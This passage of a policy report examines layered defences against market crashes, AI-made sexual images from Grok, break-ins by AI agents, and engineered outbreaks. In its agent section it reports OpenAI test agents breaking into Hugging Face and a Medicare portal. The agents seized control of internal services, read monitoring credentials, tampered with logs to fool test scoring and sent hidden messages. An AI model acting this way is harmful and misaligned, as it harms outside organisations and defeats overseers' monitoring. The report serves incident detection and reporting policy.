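1. Which step does it block? If the initial harm is the first bad trade, a broker's order check is a defence. Kill switches, price bands and halts are mostly remedies, because they act after a program has started trading badly or prices have already moved.

2. Whom does it stop? Order limits work best against accidents at a single firm, and also restrict a deliberate manipulator. Market-wide halts respond to falls that involve many firms, but they stop honest investors as well as faulty programs.

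3. What failure does it share with other layers? At Knight, the order checks and the shutdown procedure were both the firm's responsibility, and both were inadequate. An exchange's price bands do not depend on the broker's software. Similar AI models could make many firms sell together while each stays within its limits.

4. How fast does it act? An automatic order check can act before a trade takes place. The Chicago pause began within about half a second of the final drop, while Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop their system. Rules for the whole market take much longer to change, and price bands came into force only about three years after the flash crash.

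5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? Exchanges run industry-wide tests several times a year, and March 2020 tested the halts in real trading. Neither could show how the market would have behaved without them. The main cost is that people cannot trade when they may most need to. When futures were stuck at their overnight price limit in March 2020, trading in S&P 500 products fell by half, according to the trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*.

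## Laws and blocks against AI-made sexual images

Nobody can recall a picture once strangers have copied it. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Most of those people were women and some were children. Each request took only a picture and a few words, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

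Elon Musk owns X and also controls Grok's developer, xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The companies could have blocked the images in Grok or on X, where they spread. But internal documents that Vergnolle cites suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. That left governments, regulators and victims to get the images blocked.

### The first three weeks

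The Independent gave the dates of X's own changes, and Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026) gave those for Ofcom, the British regulator. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reported the national blocks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X introduces the image-editing feature |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain how it is protecting British users |
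| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users |
| By 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing people |

The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, before the formal investigation. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that the British prime minister's office complained that the restriction merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service", but said it proved X could act quickly when it wanted to. The second restriction came after the blocks and the start of the investigation. This order suggests that outside pressure worked, but public anger was also growing in the same few days, so we cannot tell from the dates which pressure mattered most.

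The blocks have the clearest link to a change in safeguards. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that some bans ended after new safety measures. A government can offer to lift a block in return for better safeguards, but while the block lasts, it also takes the chatbot away from everyone who uses it lawfully.

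The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children, according to The New York Times (2026). Across all 4.6 million images, that would be about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

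The Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. One AI model picked out the images of women from 525,000 images Grok had posted, another judged whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. A third study, by AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the generated images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026).

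The three studies agree well enough to establish the scale. But all three used AI to classify the images, so they may share some errors, particularly about age. "Sexualised" is also broader than "illegal", since many of the images showed people in bikinis. And the samples all end before X's first restriction, so they cannot show how much either restriction reduced the number of sexualised images.

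### Investigations without an outcome

In October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it must first send X a provisional view and let the company respond. The European Commission had also not decided its own case when Vergnolle wrote in early December. She cites other allegations that remain unproven. According to a report from March, French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, and lawsuits accuse the company of lacking standard safeguards.

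In the European case, the duty that should have applied before the harm comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. X had filed three annual reports, but none assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related. A safeguard that relies on a company to describe its own risks is weak if the company can leave out the riskiest product.

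Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI images that users share with one another, but not some chatbots that only talk to one user at a time. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok's account on X but not the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Ofcom says the developer restricted that app anyway after Ofcom contacted it, and later stopped British users from making pornography there. The law could not require these changes, so a less cooperative company could have refused.

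### Criminal law

Criminal law targets the person who makes or shares an image. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For an AI-made image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows, that the image was not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) notes that an ordinary swimsuit photo would probably not count as intimate. Many of Grok's bikini pictures may therefore fall outside the Act, although it has separate rules for images of minors.

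The federal crime covers publishing an image, but not making one and keeping it. In Britain, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent was already a crime, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to make one or ask someone else to. Such laws can deter a classmate or former partner whom the victim could name, but they are less likely to deter an anonymous user in another country. Police also cannot investigate millions of images one by one.

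### The 48-hour deadline

Since 19 May 2026, the second part of the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a nonconsensual image within 48 hours of a victim's request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. The request must be signed, identify the image, state in good faith that it is nonconsensual and give contact details. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

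The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including X. Within a day of the deadline, it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to the FTC's complaints site. So far, the agency seems to have sent letters but imposed no fines.

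The deadline was not in force during the Grok episode, and it would have helped only a little. CCDH's estimate implies that Grok made about 550,000 sexualised images every 48 hours. Each victim would have had to find and report the images while users could request new ones in seconds. A removal deadline is more useful against a single image that spreads than against a tool that keeps making more.

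CCDH also found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok made them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when X had removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct address. Anyone who enforces the 48-hour rule will therefore have to check that the image has been deleted as well as the post. The sample contained only about a hundred such images, and nobody knows how many had been reported, so the 29% does not measure how quickly X responds to removal requests.

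### Matching known images

A platform can look for copies itself using digital fingerprints, also called hashes. In a simple version, software shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, producing a string of 64 ones and zeros. If a new upload's string differs from a stored one in no more than, say, ten places, the software treats the upload as a copy. Compressing or resizing a picture changes only a few places in its string, so the software still recognizes it.

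StopNCII, a service for adults, calculates an image's fingerprint on the victim's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, so the victim does not have to hand over the picture. According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, the FTC's chairman asked companies to consider fingerprinting the images they remove and sharing the results with StopNCII and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Act does not require this.

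Fingerprint matching cannot detect a picture that nobody has recorded yet. If Grok makes a second image of the same woman in another pose, its string will differ from the first in perhaps 30 of the 64 places, about as many as an unrelated photo's would. Raising the limit on differences enough to catch the second image would cause too many false matches. If the strings of unrelated pictures were random, a limit of ten would wrongly match one picture in 100 million against any given fingerprint, while a limit of 30 would wrongly match about 35%. Real systems use longer strings, which reduces accidental matches but does not make the strings of two different pictures more alike.

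DNA screening has the same weakness with redesigned proteins. To catch new images, a platform needs software that classifies what a picture shows, but this software cannot determine whether the person shown consented. Provenance labels could show that AI made an image, but not whom it depicts or whether that person consented.

### Banning the applications

Removal and matching begin after an image exists. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that existing EU rules mainly dealt with how such images spread, and supported a ban on the tools that create them. The ban became part of the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists three things it prohibits:

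- selling or offering an AI system in the EU for the purpose of making such images
- offering one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them
- using a system for that purpose

The second prohibition matters most for a case like Grok, because a general-purpose chatbot is not designed to undress people in images. This prohibition makes an internal safeguard a legal requirement. Euronews (2026) reported that companies breaking the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that authorities can take a product off the EU market.

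The AI Act makes a large exception for people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Its amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) imposes no duties on them. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photo would probably fall under his country's criminal law instead.

In an early check on 3 December, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A single day is too short to judge enforcement, and the check didn't measure how much people used the sites. Monthly visits before and after a fine would be a better measure, as long as researchers also counted visits to new addresses, since a blocked service can return under another name on another website.

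Regulators can hinder nudification services by acting on the companies those services rely on. On the first day of the EU's ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with a platform, or internet providers to block it. But someone who runs an open-weight image model on their own computer doesn't rely on any of these companies.

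Britain has moved more slowly toward the same aim. The government promised a ban on nudification tools in December 2025 and said in January that it would add the ban to a policing bill. Meanwhile, Ofcom has used its existing powers. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) reports that it penalised one nudification site for failing to check its visitors' ages. Age checks protect children from seeing the site but do nothing for the people in its pictures. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave platforms a few weeks to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

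Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. X already had a duty to assess and reduce these risks, and she thinks vigorous enforcement might achieve more than a new prohibition. Her criticism applies well to X, which is large enough to fall under the older rules for very large platforms. Those rules don't impose the same duties on a small website that exists only to digitally undress people, so the ban adds protection there.

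### Free speech, wrongful removal and encryption

A badly written ban can also prohibit lawful pictures. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued to stop it. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks the apps deserve to be shunned but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. The European ban is meant to avoid this problem by allowing systems with reasonable safety measures. The Commission has not yet settled what counts as reasonable and is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. In the meantime, a cautious developer may block harmless requests, such as those for a medical illustration or a swimwear advert.

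Removal deadlines encourage a different mistake, which is deleting lawful pictures. If a platform thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it still carries an expected fine of up to $531, while deleting one user's picture costs almost nothing. The platform will usually delete the picture, and people can exploit this to remove satire, journalism or lawful pornography. Defenders of the rule reply that a platform can restore a wrongly deleted picture, but a victim cannot undo a week of circulation. That is a good reason for a short deadline, but also for letting the person who posted the picture appeal. The FTC chairman asked platforms to explain refusals to the person who complained, which does not help someone whose picture was deleted.

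The Take It Down Act exempts email and broadband providers but has no equally clear exemption for private messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the service cannot compare the pictures in it with a list of fingerprints. The service could check pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them, but digital-rights groups warn that a government could later add political material to the list. Supporters of a narrower duty answer that a platform can act when a recipient reports a picture, without scanning anyone's messages. This protects encryption but misses images that no recipient reports, probably including many shared between willing participants in a private group.

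### The five questions

1. Which step does it block? If the initial harm is publication, then criminal penalties, national blocks and bans on applications are avoidance. Fingerprint checks at upload are a defence, and removal is a remedy. For a victim who considers the making of the image itself the harm, only the first group comes in time.

2. Whom does it stop? The measures work best against casual users of a popular service whose owner has something to lose. They are weak against anonymous users abroad and people who run open-weight models at home.

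3. What failure does it share with other layers? Removal requests and fingerprints both depend on someone finding the image first, so both miss pictures that circulate in private. Ofcom and the European Commission also rely heavily on information from the company they are investigating.

4. How fast does it act? X made its first change four days after Ofcom's initial contact, and two countries had blocked Grok within about two weeks of the new feature. The formal investigations have taken most of a year, and the EU ban arrived almost 11 months after X's January restrictions.

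5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? Researchers measured the flood of images well, but did much less to measure the response. Volunteers could post altered pictures of themselves, request removal and time the result. The costs include lawful images that platforms delete to be safe, and the loss of a whole chatbot to everyone in a country that blocks it.

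## Detecting and reporting break-ins by AI agents

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools, can break into a computer without anyone noticing, whereas anyone who opens X can see an altered photograph there. In July 2026 Hugging Face caught OpenAI agents in its systems within days. In June another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government learned of it 84 days later. In both cases OpenAI was testing its models and had not told them to attack anyone, so these were accidents, not misuse.

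### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face between Saturday 11 and Monday 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security records, linked several signals and raised the alarm. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. The company published what it knew on 16 July, but could not yet say whose agents they were, which model they used or whether they had taken customers' data.

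*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in the attack, which Hugging Face assembled from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service. Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but filters meant to stop hackers blocked the work and slowed the investigation, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

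OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

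The last action that Hugging Face recovered took place on 13 July, so OpenAI's shutdown a week later did not end the attack on Hugging Face. But agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own networks until 19 July. If Hugging Face had known whom to call on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents up to six days sooner.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that it could continue. After another on 5 July, they found agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders handling the July alert did not grasp the significance. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.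 But OpenAI improved that monitoring knowing how this attack had happened, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from another agency. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack.

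Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Stage | Time taken | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the break-in | 54 days | Better monitoring at either organisation |
| OpenAI investigates before telling the agency | 30 days | A deadline that starts at discovery |
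| OpenAI's email sits unread | 1.5 days | A contact who answers at any hour |
| The agency confirms the flaw and closes the portal | 4 days | Closing the portal first, or using OpenAI's evidence |

OpenAI attributed its 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email to Services Australia arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency's security centre works around the clock, but the email did not go there.

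The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency instead began its own checks on Monday 14 September. It confirmed the flaw with its testers on 15 September and closed the portal that evening. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had learned of the break-in half an hour before the portal closed, and it contacted OpenAI on 16 September. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September.

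Nothing contained the intruder in June, and the damage stayed small mainly because the portal held statistics and no patient records. Australia's auditor had already found in 2024 that Services Australia's arrangements for cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

### Records the agents cannot change

The Australian government first learned from OpenAI what the agent had done, then searched its own logs to check the company's report. Without those logs, it would have had to rely on that report alone.

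A developer may also have incomplete records without intending to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs to trick the software scoring their test. On 19 July agents also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. An agent that controls the monitoring could delete evidence of its own actions.

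The simplest protection is to send a copy of each log entry, as soon as it is written, to another organisation where the sender cannot alter it. If the logs are too sensitive to share, the developer can instead send a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the log that changes completely if even one character of the log changes. An investigator can later recompute the hash and compare it with the outside copy. If the two differ, someone has changed the log, but this check cannot detect events that were never logged.

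### Tracing an agent to its operator

An IP address usually identifies the company that owns a machine, and that company's records identify the customer using it. The OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face through other companies' services, using strangers' credentials. An investigator who traced the address that connected directly to Hugging Face would have found an innocent customer, and would then have had to ask the next company in the chain for its records.

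Digital signatures can help websites identify and contact an agent's operator, if the operator cooperates. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other with its contact details. Its agents sign every request with the secret key, and websites check the signature with the public one. But an agent that gets out of its test environment and uses stolen credentials will probably not sign its requests. Websites could refuse unsigned visits from software, though this would shut out small developers and perhaps people who browse anonymously.

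For unsigned agents, investigators can compare records. A victim could share hashes of the stolen credentials with all the large developers, which would search their own logs for the same strings without learning the credentials. OpenAI and Hugging Face made a similar comparison by hand on 20 July. This method works only if developers keep their records long enough. OpenAI could find the June break-in in August because it still had its records from that month. The method doesn't work when a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own machines, because he controls the logs and won't search them for investigators.

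### What aviation reporting can teach

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

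Two years later the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It is run by the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, pays for it. Pilots and other aviation workers describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

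A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates the causes of accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The NTSB does not decide who should pay, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

AI developers have nothing equivalent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They still needed OpenAI's consent. A reader commenting on the report wants investigators to have the same access as the NTSB, by law if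 necessary. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outsiders to investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The comparison with aviation has limits. People usually notice a plane crash, but the agency spotted no sign of the Medicare break-in. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, whereas a report about 1,200 cooperating agents could have come from only a handful of companies. Pilots also share their passengers' danger, while a developer's agents may harm only strangers, so its staff have less personal reason to report. A detailed account of a break-in can also help the next intruder, unlike a warning about a mountain, which helps only pilots.

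### Duties in the EU, California and New York

Many older laws require the victim to report a break-in. EU data protection law, for example, gives an organisation 72 hours to report a leak of personal data after learning of it. Such laws cannot help when the victim has not noticed the break-in. The newer AI laws require the developer to report it.

| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
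|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | A "serious incident", such as death, grave damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | A "critical safety incident", described below | Close to California's after amendments in 2026 |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours from establishing or reasonably believing that an incident occurred |
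| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Hugging Face | Arguable | Arguable | Not in force; arguable under the new rules |
| Medicare | Doubtful | Almost certainly not | Not in force; almost certainly not under the new rules |

A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face would fit the description of a serious breach. But the AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, played a smaller part and ran with reduced safeguards.

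California's law lists four kinds of incident. Two are death or injury caused by a theft of model weights, and death or injury caused by a loss of control over the model. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only this last kind might cover the Hugging Face incident, and lawyers could argue over whether hidden messages and attempted tampering qualify. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill.

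OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying it, sooner than any of these deadlines would have required. If a 72-hour reporting period had started with the alert of 5 July, it would have ended on 8 July, three days before the break-in. A duty to report only completed harm does not require a warning before the break-in.

In the Medicare case, even a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 26 August, 15 days before OpenAI's email. But under all three laws, the report goes to a regulator, not to the victim, so a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento would still have had to tell Services Australia about the security flaw in its portal.

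Australia is preparing its own duty to report AI incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). National standards due by the end of 2026 are to set out how to notify the authorities, but the government has not decided the deadline for doing so, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they support mandatory reporting of incidents caused by agents, according to *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

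### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Hugging Face took a week to learn whose agents had attacked it. If a similar attack hit a military network, the government that ran it might suspect a rival state and retaliate before the developer had found its mistake. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

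A channel for governments to warn each other of break-ins by AI agents has a precedent in the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might be mistaken for an attack. But each government knew where its own warheads were, whereas a government can say that an agent came from one of its companies only if the company has noticed and told it. The channel also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A state that ordered an attack could also use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

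### Leaks, lawsuits and too many reports

A report about an unrepaired flaw can help attackers if it leaks, as the early leaks about PHP showed. That is a reason to limit what the first notice contains, but a poor reason to delay it. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August which page to take offline without describing the method to anyone else. Early notices will contain mistakes, and OpenAI and Hugging Face both later changed parts of their accounts of the July attack. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these changes don't count against public reporting as long as the companies date and explain them.

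Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said the case was likely to raise questions about liability. A company's lawyers may advise it to finish a long internal inquiry before admitting anything.

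Australia plans to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. It took a similar approach to ransomware in 2023, when it proposed compulsory reports on a "no fault, no liability" basis, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia ups ante on cyber security*. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could then run careless tests and avoid penalties by reporting any break-ins that resulted. A narrower rule could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them act on what they find independently and letting the victim sue.

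Agencies may also receive more reports than they can read. ASD issued over 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in a year, up 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. That is about 12 a day, and AI developers don't yet have a duty to report. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, and reporting one in a million would produce 1,000 reports per billion runs.

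Limiting reports to severe damage would reduce their number but would have excluded the Medicare case, which Services Australia classed as "low" impact. A better rule would require immediate notice whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, however little it does there. Developers could keep records of failed attempts and unusual behaviour inside their own networks, and send regulators a summary every few months. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would then have reached a regulator too late to prevent the July attack, unless the rule also required immediate notice when agents take control of the system meant to contain them.

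### The five questions

1. Which step does it block? If the initial harm is the break-in, detection and notice are remedies for the first victim. They can be a defence for the next one, if the warning arrives in time. Logs and signatures do not count as separate layers unless someone examines them and can act.

2. Whom does it stop? Reporting duties work best for accidents at large developers that keep records and obey the law. Criminals will not report themselves, so their victims have to rely on their own monitoring and on the companies whose services the agents pass through.

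3. What failure does it share with other layers? An agent that takes over a developer's network may disable the monitoring as well as the controls. Victims and developers may use similar AI models to sort alerts and so overlook the same attack. Each may also assume that the other will raise the alarm.

4. How fast does it act? On 11 July the agents shared Hugging Face's internal credentials with one another 26 minutes after first obtaining them. Legal deadlines run to days, so only automatic detection and staff with the authority to disconnect a system can limit a break-in while it is happening. Notices serve mainly to close the flaw and find other victims.

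5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? The two cases were unplanned tests, and Hugging Face did far better than Services Australia, though it faced a much larger and noisier attack. Governments could run a cheap test by sending each agency a harmless notice at three on a Sunday morning and timing the response. The costs include staff on call, storage for years of logs, and some loss of privacy for people whose data appears in them.

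## Detecting and containing an engineered outbreak

If someone designs a pathogen with the help of AI, and neither trained refusals nor checks on DNA orders stop them, it can spread before anyone notices. The remaining defences are surveillance to find the outbreak, respirators and cleaner air to slow it, and tests, drugs and vaccines to end it. Governments built most of these defences for natural disease, and some work even if nobody knows which pathogen is spreading.

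### What ten days are worth

If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days (3 × log2(10)). Officials who notice an outbreak when 0.1% of people have been infected therefore have about ten more days to respond than officials who notice it at 1%. In a country of 100 million, they start with 100,000 infections instead of a million. Infections also double while officials wait three days for a laboratory result.

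The effects of independent measures against transmission multiply. Suppose each case infects three others. A measure that halves transmission lowers that number to 1.5, so 100 new cases still grow to 150, 225 and 338 over the next three rounds of infection. A second, independent measure that also halves transmission lowers the number to 0.75. The 100 cases then lead to 75, 56 and 42, and about 300 more people catch the disease before the outbreak ends.

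A second measure adds less if it fails for the same people as the first. Suppose each case would otherwise infect three others, half the population follows each of two rules, and following either rule completely stops a person from infecting others. If people decide about each rule independently, a quarter follow neither, and each case infects 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 others. If the same half follow both rules, each case infects 1.5 others, the same as with one rule alone. Cleaning the air in a school or office helps here because it also protects people who ignore every rule.

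### Looking for viruses in sewage

Infected people shed many viruses into the sewers, so one sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole town, including people who feel well or never see a doctor. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University report, compares three ways to analyse such samples.

| Method | What it can find | Sensitivity | Cost and delay |
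|---|---|---|---|
| PCR, which copies a chosen genetic sequence until a machine can detect it | Only pathogens the laboratory has chosen in advance | Highest | Usually cheapest and fastest |
| Hybrid capture, which picks out sequences on a long list | Many known pathogens at once | Medium | In between |
| Untargeted sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is there | In principle any pathogen, including a new one | Lowest | Dearer, and typically at least several days |

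Most field results come from PCR. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), a Harvard report, cites evidence that the COVID-19 virus appeared in sewage four to seven days before clinical cases surged. If infections double every three days, starting the response that much earlier means 2.5 to 5 times fewer infections when it begins. In Colorado, sewage tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases, and officials who traced the patients' contacts found five more. Oregon researchers found measles in stored samples from about ten weeks before the first reported cases, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. Nobody had tested the Oregon samples at the time, so ten weeks is the warning that prompt testing could have given.

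PCR can miss even a variant of a virus it is designed to detect. In February 2026, sewage tests in Wisconsin missed a measles case caused by a strain that accounted for 5% to 10% of US cases the year before (EIN Presswire, *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*). Laboratories later had to modify the test. PCR could miss an engineered pathogen in the same way, which is the main argument for untargeted sequencing.

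Untargeted sequencing has to detect small amounts of virus among much larger amounts of other material. The review *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of the genetic fragments came from any virus, even after researchers had removed solids and bacteria. Most of those viruses infect bacteria or plants. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* concluded that the untargeted method was not sensitive enough to track human viruses in detail.

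Laboratories can compensate by reading more fragments. CASPER, a network of American laboratories, typically reads about a billion pairs per sample, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches the data for known pathogens and signs of genetic engineering. If one pair in 100 million came from a new virus, a sample would yield about ten viral pairs. At one in a billion, it would yield one on average, and 37% of samples would yield none. Adalja and colleagues report that CASPER has detected a single case of measles in Cook County, Illinois, but analysts already know how to recognise measles.

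The cost of untargeted sequencing is falling, and a programme in Houston does it for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing a treatment plant twice a week would cost $52,000 a year, and testing 1,000 plants would cost $52 million. False alarms may be a larger problem than cost. If 0.1% of those 2,000 weekly samples wrongly suggested a new pathogen, officials would face two false alarms a week. They could check each alarm against the next sample, but that would mean waiting three or four days, and infections would at least double in that time.

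### Sampling travellers

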